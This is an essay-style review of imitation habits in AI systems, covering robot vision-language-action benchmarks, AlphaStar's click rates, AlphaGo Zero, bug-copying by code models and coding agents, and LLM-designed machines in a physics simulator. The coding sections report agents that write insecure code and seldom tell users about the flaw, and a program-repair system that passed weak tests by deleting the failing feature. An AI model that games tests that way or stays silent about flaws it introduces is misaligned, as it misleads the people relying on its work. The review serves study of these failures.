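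Reinforcement learning could remove the human pace without needing a person to control the robot's speed. Its aim is often to maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 for success counts for 0.37 after 100 steps and only 0.13 after 200, so the robot earns more by finishing sooner, even if every teacher dawdled. But according to Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, typical methods of this kind need millions of interactions, which is impractical for most real tasks. Yang and colleagues wanted to replace their operator with reinforcement learning but found no algorithm that learned from as little data.

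### Positions

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers commonly compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models now score above 90%, but LIBERO tests them on the tasks they trained on, with the objects shifted so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. A policy can therefore score well by reaching to where the bottle stood in the demonstrations.

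Two benchmarks from 2025 change the scenes more. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the objects' appearance and position, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Scores for three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, fell from above 90% to as low as zero. Moving the objects and changing the task lowered scores the most.

The individual failures look very much like replayed demonstrations. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm reached for its usual place and grasped nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was just "xxx". One model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

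Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Success rates for five of them, in per cent, were:

| Model | Ordinary LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm's starting pose changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 |
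| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 |

Adding irrelevant objects to the scene made little difference to several of the models, but moving the target object made them perform much worse. Fei and colleagues conclude that these models had learned the target's position rather than how to recognize it.

High scores on reworded instructions are weak evidence that a model follows instructions. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, picking out a named object, and did much worse only on long tasks with several stages. When Fei and colleagues changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models often carried out the original task.

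The likely reason is that the words added little during training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that a recording pairs many images and movements with a single sentence, so a model has far more variety to learn from in the images than in the language. If a scene also appears with only one task, the model can predict the movement from the image alone, which makes the scene a cue like the brake light.

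Some accounts overstate these results. The models rely on camera images rather than just replaying movements, because success fell nearly to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras. OpenVLA-OFT can manage some tasks without instructions, but language still affects it. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, added competing text to the instructions, its success fell to 0.4% of the normal level.

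Failure from a new camera position is also ambiguous, because the model may have tied its movements to the old view or may simply be unable to interpret the new one. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test for copying that separates these explanations. During training, a policy saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. The researchers then swapped the views. The policy never completed the task it was instructed to do, but 73% of the time it carried out a task from the group it had seen from that view in training. It could evidently act from the new view, and it was using the view to choose which task to carry out.

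The remedy begins with altered copies of recordings that show the same events with a different viewpoint, lighting or background. An encoder, a network that compresses video into a list of numbers, learns to produce matching numbers for the same events. The policy then learns to predict the encoder's description of the next few moments and uses that prediction to choose its movements. In the swapped test, it completed the right task 58% of the time and the wrong one only 5% of the time. This is the clearest case of cargo-cult imitation among the position experiments, because a robot that relies on the camera view fails when the view no longer indicates the task.

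### What raised the scores in 2026

More varied demonstrations help a lot with some changes. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of successful attempts in altered scenes, and its overall LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but it reached only 30.3% with a changed starting pose.

By November 2026, Liang and colleagues had reached 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus with a fairly small model pretrained without any dataset made for that benchmark. They combined demonstrations from many kinds of robot and expressed all the movements relative to the camera. They also turned still photographs into training examples by calculating, from the geometry of the scene, how a gripper would have to move to follow an instruction. The same photograph could appear with different instructions that required different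 movements, so the image alone no longer determined the correct movement. They sometimes left the instruction out during training, which let them strengthen its influence when the robot was in use, and they report that doing so consistently improved success.

Other methods fix some weaknesses and leave others:

- *Starting pose.* *Flow2Act* (2026) adds a step that anticipates how things will move. With a changed starting pose, this raised the scores of three different models by 19 to 50 points.
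- *Camera.* *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall but only 60.9% when the camera moves.
- *Layout.* *StellaVLA* (2026) supplies a demonstration as part of the model's input and reaches 85.1%. When the objects are rearranged, it gains only 0.1 points over a comparable model, because the positions in the demonstration no longer match the scene.

Reinforcement learning does not automatically help. RIPT-VLA, which was trained this way, scored 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus, while OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation, scored 69.6%. If the bottle is always in its usual place during training, a policy can keep earning the reward by reaching for that place.

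LIBERO-PRO has remained harder. *HABILIS Brain 0* (September 2026) describes a policy that scored 93% with reworded instructions but only 18% with moved objects and 21% with changed tasks. Xu and colleagues trained the movement-producing part of their model without any language, then added the instructions. Their model averaged 27% across moved objects and changed tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5 and zero for OpenVLA and π0. *PREM* (2026) adds a memory to π0.5, which raised its score with moved objects from 25.7% to 43.1%.

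*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports a larger gain for a language model that plans for the robot. The model's score across moved objects and changed tasks rose from 18.1% to 65.1% when it imitated a larger planner with a memory of earlier work. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 71.0%. Most of the improvement came from imitating a teacher that could already adapt its plans to the scene.

Reasoning during the task can use many tokens, though. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained only on LIBERO, which succeeded in 74.4% of its attempts at the ordinary LIBERO tasks. Its success rate fell to 21.9% when it reasoned with little effort. A third of its attempts at the long tasks ended because it reached its limit of 256,000 tokens.

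The LIBERO-PRO scores are only roughly comparable. *RageVLA* (2026) found that the benchmark's release contains two different tests of moved objects, and that some test programs give the robot the old instruction but check whether it has achieved the new goal, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would fail. Some very low scores for changed tasks may therefore reflect missing information rather than copying. Fei and colleagues' experiment with the soup and the tomato sauce avoids this problem because they changed the instruction along with the goal.

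Newer tests cover more kinds of disturbance. *LIBERO-MOR*, from November 2026, applies 22, including blurred images, delayed commands and faulty joint readings. Seven models that scored between 79% and 97% in undisturbed scenes fell to between 40% and 63%. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of its normal rate on average. That result shows fragility but is weak evidence about imitation, since a robot that cannot see the bottle may miss it however it learned to reach.

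## AlphaStar and the needless clicks of human players

Computer games are better than robots for testing whether training on results removes habits learned by imitation, because robots practise slowly and a program can play thousands of matches at once. In January 2019 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a program that had learned the game StarCraft II from human matches and then from its own. People soon disputed whether it had kept the human habit of making needless clicks.

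In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings and command armies in real time. Professionals issue hundreds of commands a minute, many of which do nothing. A player may click the same spot several times or switch back and forth between groups of units, perhaps to keep their fingers warm. The usual measure of speed, actions per minute, counts many of these needless commands along with the useful ones.

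### How AlphaStar learned

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the finished system. Its training began with behaviour cloning on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. At each step the network predicted what the human did next, with which units and where, and how long to wait before acting again, so it learned the human pace directly. The researchers then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players.

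The resulting network already ranked above 84% of human players. The imitating network behind an earlier version had reached only about Gold level, the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues, but even that surprised the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019) explains that an imitator's worst-case error grows with the square of the number of decisions, and a StarCraft game has thousands. Irpan guesses that recordings from players of many skill levels include enough mistakes, and recoveries from them, to keep the imitator on track.

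The second stage was reinforcement learning in a league of AlphaStar's own copies. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The main versions played against themselves and against saved copies of earlier versions, while other versions, called exploiters, trained to find their weaknesses. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

This stage didn't score results alone. It also penalised AlphaStar whenever its choices drifted from those of the network that had imitated humans. Leaving out some technical terms, training tried to maximise:

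average result − β · D(imitating policy, current policy)

Here D measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the imitating policy often repeats a click in a quiet moment. If the extra click never loses a game, dropping it does not improve the first term but increases the penalty, so AlphaStar's training could preserve this harmless habit.

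### The argument about speed

The earlier version shown in January had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. According to DeepMind's announcement of the matches, *AlphaStar* (2019), AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind attributed the low rate partly to imitation of human replays, and credited the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking.

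Aleksi Pietikäinen, a StarCraft follower, disputed this in an essay published a few days later. As Boing Boing summarised it, he argued that AlphaStar had picked up needless clicking from the human recordings and couldn't unlearn it. Under a strict speed limit, these clicks would have used up the actions it needed for fighting, so DeepMind had to loosen the limit. AlphaStar then learned to use the extra actions for bursts of precise commands that no human could match, and it won with those.

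Irpan (2019) reports that viewers saw AlphaStar act in bursts of 900 and even 1,500 actions a minute. DeepMind had set limits of 600 a minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over 60 seconds. The first limit allows 50 actions in 5 seconds, so a program that used all 50 in the first 2 seconds would reach a rate of 1,500 a minute. DeepMind's researchers also pointed out that the game's counter gives some actions extra weight, so the displayed rate could exceed the limit.

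The averages were misleading too. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's key settings had inflated his average and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

So Pietikäinen was right that the speed limit permitted superhuman play. His explanation for the loose limit is much weaker. In the discussion under Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all*, one critic quoted the essay's admissions that parts were "pure speculation" and that its author was a layman. The critic also found the essay inconsistent because Pietikäinen treated all of AlphaStar's clicks as useful when comparing its speed with a human's, but theorized that it had learned to make useless ones.

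Both could be true if AlphaStar clicked needlessly when little was happening and precisely in battle. A defender of the essay cited a remark by Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, that early agents trained with very low action limits "did not micro at all", meaning that they never learned to control individual units in a fight. The remark fits Pietikäinen's explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the agents had too few actions to make such control worthwhile, whether or not they wasted any.

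Other readers asked why DeepMind would have tolerated the habit. A very small penalty for each click would discourage useless ones, or engineers could replay the human games, find the commands that changed nothing and delete them before training. Neither fix looks difficult, so it is less likely that DeepMind loosened the limit because it couldn't break the habit.

### What AlphaStar did with its clicks

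In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) of the research group AI Impacts used replays to examine what each player was doing at the fastest moments. In their second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute over 5 seconds and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game.

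Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's five games against MaNa with 15 games between human professionals. The humans often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat, but their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350. After setting aside needless commands and routine production orders, he couldn't confidently identify any human who exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for 5 seconds of combat 14 times, and over 500 six times.

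Korzekwa found no needless clicking in those bursts. This supports Pietikäinen's complaint about fairness and undercuts the idea that the high numbers were a leftover human habit. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the match, though he thought the question was harder to settle than many critics did. His analysis focused on combat, so it doesn't show what AlphaStar did in quiet moments, when the training rules would make a useless habit most likely to survive.

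AlphaStar probably could not copy one common form of needless clicking, which is switching between groups of units without giving them orders. Humans assign these groups to keys, whereas AlphaStar selected units directly as part of giving a command. Korzekwa had never known a high-level human to play without these groups, but he noted that they were not used in replays thought to show the later version. AlphaStar could still give repeated orders to the same units.

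### The stricter limits of October

To settle part of the dispute, Irpan had proposed tightening the limits, especially over short periods, to see whether AlphaStar could find another way to win. DeepMind did tighten them, and the October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), gives a maximum of 22 agent actions in any 5 seconds. That is 264 a minute, although one agent action can count as up to three on the game's own counter. AlphaStar also had to move a camera around the map, as humans do, and each camera movement used up an action.

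Under these rules, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. The game has a second counter designed to leave out redundant commands. By this count, AlphaStar averaged 187 actions a minute when playing as the Protoss, the race it had used in January, with a maximum of 587. Human Protoss players averaged 165, with a maximum of 1,814.

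AlphaStar's style also changed. TLO, who was by then advising DeepMind, told Rock Paper Shotgun (*I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*) that the earlier play had been "a little bit degenerate". A single type of unit and one perfectly executed attack would often end the game. He saw more varied strategies very soon after the new limits came in. TLO is a co-author of the *Nature* paper, so he isn't a neutral witness, but an experiment in that paper supports his account.

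Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar under different action limits and rated them on the Elo scale, on which a larger gap means a more one-sided match. The version with the October limit was rated 1,540. Halving the limit barely changed the rating, to 1,536, while cutting it to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419. Doubling the limit gave 1,411, and removing it gave 1,392. The researchers suggest that agents allowed more actions focus on refining battle control instead of exploring strategies.

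These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AlphaStar needed a loose limit to make room for useless clicks. Another test also counts against that idea. Copies of the network trained only by imitation played each other under various limits, and the October limit didn't weaken the network, even though any needless clicking it had learned should still have been there without reinforcement learning to remove it.

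However, the paper describes the limit as 22 "non-duplicate" actions. If repeated commands didn't count towards the total, AlphaStar could have kept repeating them. The October system also differed from January's in its training league, training time and view of the map, so its success doesn't show why DeepMind chose the earlier limit.

Nobody appears to have run the copying test or the function test on AlphaStar's needless clicks. For the copying test, researchers would train one version on the original recordings and another on recordings with the useless commands deleted, then compare how often each version clicked needlessly. For the function test, they would block only the useless commands in a finished version and see whether it won less often. A speed limit can't replace the function test because it blocks useful commands too.

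Korzekwa tried something like the function test on himself. He played the game's built-in opponent twice, once normally at 50 actions a minute and once at 130, deliberately adding needless clicks. The games went about equally well, but he hadn't kept up the extra clicking during combat. He also played only two games and described himself as not very good. The popular story that AlphaStar couldn't unlearn human clicking is therefore unproven, and the evidence from October makes its strongest version unlikely.

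### Go without human games

A cleaner comparison between imitation and training on results comes from the board game Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. They also trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves.

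The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, and at first it also played better, but within 24 hours of training AlphaGo Zero was beating it. As with Cowling's robot arms, a lower error in predicting humans did not mean better performance. Some of the human moves the network had learned to predict were evidently worse than those AlphaGo Zero found for itself.

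That comparison is between imitation alone and reinforcement learning alone, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning removes habits left by imitation. A closer test is the match against another opponent, AlphaGo Master, which had learned from human games and then through reinforcement learning. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. One would expect this result if some human habits had survived and weakened Master's play. But Master also used hand-designed input features, so the human games weren't the only difference.

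### What the human games were good for

Learning from scratch worked badly in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues removed AlphaStar's uses of human data and rated what was left, in a simplified set-up with one map and one race:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from the imitating policy | 1,400 |
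| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Zero on this scale is the score of a program that never acts, and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418. So without human data, AlphaStar lost to an opponent meant for beginners. A much longer run might have done better, since these experiments were shorter than the main one.

Good strategies are hard to find by chance. AlphaStar chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and learns whether it won only after thousands of steps. Once it is good at fighting with ground units, for example, its first clumsy attempts to use aircraft will lose games, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units, even though aircraft might eventually be stronger. Recordings of human games show it competent air attacks that it would almost never stumble on.

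The table also shows that starting from human play wasn't enough. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points without the penalty, and introducing the penalty added another 380. Under the paper's rating formula, a lead of 380 points means winning about 72% of games. Without the penalty to keep them close to human play, the agents tended to abandon strategies that took a long time to produce benefits. However, the penalty discourages departures from pointless clicks as well as from valuable openings.

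Current language models also learn first by imitating human text and then by reinforcement learning. Their developers have often added a similar penalty for drifting from the model trained by imitation. A human habit is most likely to disappear from their output if keeping it lowers the reward by more than dropping it would add to the penalty.

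## Generated code that copies bugs and habits

Language models learn to program largely by predicting the next token of code that people have published, and much of that code contains mistakes. A file with one bug is more likely than average to have another, so the most accurate prediction of what follows buggy code is often more buggy code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classes this as unwanted imitation because the user wants the best code the model can write rather than the most likely code.

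Suppose that 80% of published files come from careful programmers, who put a subtle bug in 5% of their functions, and the rest come from careless ones, who put one in 40%. Overall, 12% of functions have a bug. If a file opens with three buggy functions, its author is almost certainly careless, and the chance of a bug in the next function is about 40%. After three clean functions, it is about 7%. A model that predicts well will reproduce both rates, even if it could have written the function correctly. A model too weak to notice the bugs would write one 12% of the time in either case. So the gap between the bug rates after buggy code and after clean code can grow as models get better at prediction.

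### Clean and buggy prompts

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and tested whether it copies bugs from examples. The researchers used 158 short Python problems, each with a written description and automatic tests. For 30 of these, they wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as counting one item too few. They then gave Codex a new problem preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three subtly wrong ones, or none.

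Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after clean ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Larger models still solved more problems than smaller ones, even after buggy solutions. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

This passes the copying test because only the examples changed. It also passes the function test, since a bug that makes a program fail its tests serves no useful purpose. The researchers considered whether unusual input had confused Codex, but thought this probably had little effect because public code contains many bugs like the ones they wrote.

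### Bugs the models had not been shown

Later studies tested whether models reproduce particular bugs that aren't in the prompt. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) took 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects that were later fixed. They gave each model the code before the buggy line and checked whether it continued with the known bug, the known fix or something else. The largest version of Codex wrote the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times.

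The ratio of two bugs to every correct line comes only from places where a programmer had already made a mistake, perhaps because the wrong line looks natural there, so it isn't Codex's overall error rate. Codex assigned similar probabilities to the bugs and the fixes it wrote. The bugs it reproduced had also been hard for people to spot, with a median of 265 saved changes to the project before someone fixed them, compared with 106 where Codex wrote the fix. Codex may have made the same mistakes for the same reason as the programmers, without copying any of them.

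Jesse and colleagues then used another model to write a comment describing the code around the line, and added it to the prompt:

| Comment in the prompt | Known bugs | Known fixes | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| Based on the corrected line | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| Based on the buggy line | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |

A comment based on the corrected line may give away part of the answer, but Codex's ratio also improved with comments based on the buggy line, which can't. Jesse and colleagues suspect that comments of any kind steer Codex towards the more reliable, well-documented code it saw in training, the reverse of the careless-programmer effect. But the seven other models they tested had a worse ratio with comments based on buggy lines.

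Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, used much the same design with newer models and 546 real Java bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection. GPT-4o produced an exact copy of the original bug 152 times and of the fix 151 times. Of its lines that were closer to the bug than to the fix, 83% were exact copies of the bug, compared with 15% for Gemma-7B, a small open model. The paper's reported average of 44% is too high, since pooling the seven models in its own table gives about 40%.

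GPT-4o had probably memorised some of these files. On a collection of bugs from 2021 to 2023, which it was less likely to have seen, it wrote the exact bug in 6% of cases, compared with 28% on the first collection, and exact fixes outnumbered exact bugs by 212 to 117. The two collections may differ in other ways, but "replicator" seems to better describe how GPT-4o handled a famous test set than how it writes new code. Neither study is a copying test, because neither altered the training data.

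### Coding agents in 2026

Programmers often disable old code by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, removed a faulty passage from each of 1,000 Python files and put it back nearby as a comment. They had the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor fill the gap. The assistants produced more faults than they did with no such comment or with a random one. They could complete the faulty pattern even when half of the comment was missing. Labelling the comment "Vulnerable" had little effect, and telling the assistants to ignore it reduced the faults by 21.84% at most. The test is a little unfair, because a disabled passage beside a gap looks like a hint about what belongs there.

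Current coding agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools, have more opportunity to copy because they read through a project's files before they write anything. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Their more realistic experiment used 20 tasks from open-source C and C++ projects, such as the video tool FFmpeg. For each task, they removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory fault and asked the agent to write it again from a description. Similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety checks in one version and lacked them in the other. They then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the fault.

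One task was to build a file path, which required checking that there was room for it in memory. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol included this check when a neighbouring file had it and left it out when the file did not.

All five agents wrote secure code 25 to 49 percentage points less often in the insecure version. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. An instruction to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about copying bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points.

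When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the specific flaw about 70% of the time. Without being asked, however, three of the five agents never warned the user about the flaw, and the other two did so in at most 12% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence of what produced the code, but these agree with the experiment.

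This is strong evidence of cargo-cult imitation. The task stayed the same while the neighbouring code changed, and adding the missing check prevents the crash. A lack of information is a poor explanation, because Sun and colleagues had confirmed that each project contained enough to show that the check was necessary. However, they selected places where similar code existed, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work.

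In a second experiment, three of the agents built small web services alongside finished ones that they did not need to consult. The share of new services that were correct and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the finished services were insecure and rose by 4.4 when they were secure, compared with when there were no finished services.

In the second experiment, neighbours whose flaws couldn't occur in the new service had only small and inconsistent effects on the agents' code. This also counts against a simple version of the careless-programmer explanation. If the agents were inferring that the project's programmers were careless, any insecure neighbour should have made the agents' code worse. The agents seem mainly to copy particular patterns that fit the task.

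The effect has persisted since 2021. It is harder to tell whether it has shrunk, because the Codex researchers measured wrong answers to short puzzles, while Sun and colleagues measured security flaws in large projects. Measuring a trend would require running the same test on old and new models.

### A pause copied from the next function

Harmless habits are harder to judge than bugs. Imagine a shop's program with several functions that read a weight from an electronic scale. Each one waits half a second first, because the scale needs time to settle. A programmer asks a model for a function that adds up a list of prices, and it writes this:

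```python
def total(prices):
    time.sleep(0.5)  # let the scale settle
    return sum(prices)
```

Adding prices doesn't involve the scale, so the pause looks like what the Jargon File calls cargo cult programming. To test for copying, we remove the pauses from the neighbouring functions and repeat the request several times with each version of the file. If the pause appears in nine out of ten answers with the original file and in none with the altered one, the model was copying it.

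For the function test, we delete the pause from `total` and run the whole program, not just this function. The next step might read the scale, and the pause could be accidentally giving the scale time to settle. If the totals are still right and arrive half a second sooner, and the later steps still work, the pause was useless.

### Outdated calls and needless code

A library is a collection of ready-made functions. When its maintainers deprecate a function, it still works for now, but programmers should use a replacement. PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, and replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that programmers eventually update only 22% of calls to deprecated functions. Models are therefore trained on many of these outdated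 calls.

Wang and colleagues gave seven models 28,125 unfinished Python functions, each cut off just before a call that had an old and a new version. All seven sometimes used the old version, and how often depended heavily on whether the function came from outdated or up-to-date code. This suggests that the models copy from context but doesn't prove it, since outdated and up-to-date functions differ in other ways. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a study in which 37.4% of the library calls that GPT-3.5 predicted were deprecated.

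Code that uses outdated calls often still runs. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored models on tasks where both an old and a new call would work. One system passed 80.49% of the tasks when either call counted as correct, but only 50.00% when old calls counted as failures. The difference was smallest, at 3.66 points, for a system that looked up documentation for the right version of the library. Some outdated calls may therefore come from missing information rather than from a habit that persists even when the model has the right documentation.

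Needless error handling is code that guards against failures that can't happen or don't matter, such as checking that a list exists one line after creating it. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tested eight models for unnecessary defensive work of this kind and found it pervasive. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at avoiding it.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) examines cases where an agent and a human both fixed a problem but the agent's fix was longer. A language model sorted the reasons into five categories, including "overly defensive" code. This comparison is close to a function test, because the shorter fix shows that the extra lines weren't needed to solve the problem. However, the sorting instructions assumed that the human fix was the best possible one, and an extra check might catch a rare input the human overlooked. Neither study shows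 that the models got the habit from human code.

People also often complain that models write comments that restate the code and use design patterns that aren't needed, such as interchangeable payment modules for a shop that only takes cash. There seem to be no comparable measurements of how often either happens. Comments complicate the function test. Deleting one from a finished program cannot change what the program does, but a model writes each line based on the text before it, and Jesse and colleagues found that a comment could change whether the next line was a bug. To test whether a model's comments are useless, we would have to stop it from writing them and see whether the code got worse.

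### What training on tests can correct

Matching the surrounding code is often what the user wants. A project that still runs on a 2020 version of PyTorch needs the old call because the new one doesn't exist in that version. Consistent code is also easier to maintain. In Sun and colleagues' web-service experiment, telling agents to follow the existing style made their code more secure when the surrounding code was secure. Warning them about copied bugs reduced both this benefit and the harm from copying insecure code. The instructions changed how much the agents copied but didn't make them much better at choosing what to copy.

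Some of the needless code may come from how models are scored rather than from imitation. A model rewarded for passing hidden tests loses nothing by adding an unnecessary check, and occasionally the check will help it pass. Human reviewers may also mistake length for care, especially if they only skim. Developers who have to work with the code seem to like it less. *ParanoiaEval* found that unnecessary defensive work harms them, and cites research in which overengineering was a leading reason for undoing agents' changes. Counting needless checks in the same model's code before and after reward training would help show which explanation is right.

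Reinforcement learning on test results can correct copied bugs, but it is only as good as the tests. The Codex paper cites an earlier program-repair system in which most proposed fixes passed weak tests by deleting the feature that had failed.

Ordinary tests also miss many security flaws. Sun and colleagues built secure and insecure versions of each neighbouring service, and both passed every test of whether the service worked. Training a model only on those tests would not favour the secure version. It also would not discourage outdated calls that still run, or the half-second pause unless the tests had a strict time limit.

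Developers can catch some of these habits by adding known attacks to the tests or by counting outdated calls as failures. But comments that restate the code and unnecessary layers of design don't change what the program does, so tests of its behaviour can't detect them. A person or another model has to read the code to find them.

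## Machines designed by language models in a physics simulator

Tests on code mostly check whether a program gives the right output, while a physics simulator can run a whole machine and record where every part goes. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2025) uses a simulator to test whether language models can design working cars, catapults and other machines. Many of the designs look right but don't work, mostly because the models lost track of where the parts were in space. This is a simpler explanation than cargo-cult imitation, although the failures can look like it, as when a catapult has an arm, a pivot and a counterweight but can't throw.

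### A machine as a list of parts

The researchers' test environment, BesiegeField, runs on Besiege, a game in which players build machines from standard parts and run them. A model receives a written request and a catalogue of 27 parts, such as wooden blocks, wheels, hinges, springs and weights. It answers with a list that gives each part's type and number, the earlier part it attaches to (its parent) and the face of the parent it sits on. A spring has two parents. The software works out every part's position and direction from these attachments.

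The game's own files instead give each part's coordinates and rotation. When five models tried to write catapults in this format, three failed in all eight of their attempts to produce anything the software could read.

The main benchmark has seven families of tasks:

- *Movement:* drive along a track.
- *Throwing:* launch a boulder.
- *Delivery:* carry a large stone across terrain.
- *Jumping:* clear obstacles.
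- *Lifting:* raise a weight.
- *Flying:* gain height or pass markers in the air.
- *Gearing:* place cogs so that a powered cog turns a distant one.

Zhang and colleagues left out an eighth task, fetching an object from a place such as the bottom of a well, because it needs steering as well as a good design. In the other tasks, the motors follow a fixed schedule, so the score depends on the machine and not on a driver.

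A machine scores zero if the software can't read the list or if its parts overlap badly. Otherwise the score is a physical result, such as the distance a car travels or the number of successful jumps out of ten. In the throwing task, a wall surrounds the building area so that a machine can't carry the boulder forward instead of throwing it.

### One catapult from request to simulation

Zhang and colleagues published the working notes for a catapult designed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the best catapults in their comparison. The task was to design a machine that uses leverage to throw one boulder in an arc, as far, high and fast as possible.

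Gemini split the job into a support frame and a powered throwing arm. It built a wide base with a tower of three wooden blocks on one side, and mounted the arm on the tower. When the researchers' program prompted it to inspect the design, Gemini warned that a single unbraced column would collapse. The next version kept the column and added a counterweight and two rubber bands, which are the game's springs. Its main parts were:

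| Number | Part | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Wooden block at the top of the tower | 7, the block below it |
| 10 | Motorised pivot | 8 |
| 11 | Log serving as the arm | 10 |
| 12 | Cup | 11 |
| 13 | Boulder | 12 |
| 14 | Counterweight | 10 |
| 15, 16 | Rubber bands | 8 and the base |

This machine is recognisably a catapult, but in the simulator the top of its tower broke off within 0.4 seconds. The boulder flew more than 8 units backwards (a small block is one unit wide) while the pivot flew forwards, so the motor was probably swinging the arm the wrong way. The boulder then came back towards the machine, and the simulator scored this as a throw of 5.63 units, so a score above zero evidently doesn't prove that a machine threw anything forwards.

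The rubber bands were attached to the wrong parent part, so they pulled on the tower instead of the arm. In another catapult, Gemini planned to run them from the base to the short end of the arm to whip the long end upwards. After reading the simulator's report, Gemini proposed removing the counterweight and both bands, which amounts to a function test, and predicted a clean throw. But none of those changes reverses the motor, and the published example ends before the next attempt.

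A single wrong entry in the list can ruin a machine. If the log's parent were part 8 instead of part 10, the catapult would look almost the same, but the arm would be fixed to the tower and the motor would turn only the counterweight. Direction matters as much, since a powered wheel has to face sideways to drive a car forward and provides no drive if it faces up or down. In another of Gemini's catapults, the cup was in slightly the wrong place and the boulder never left properly. The machine worked once the researchers moved the cup by hand, so the overall plan had been sound.

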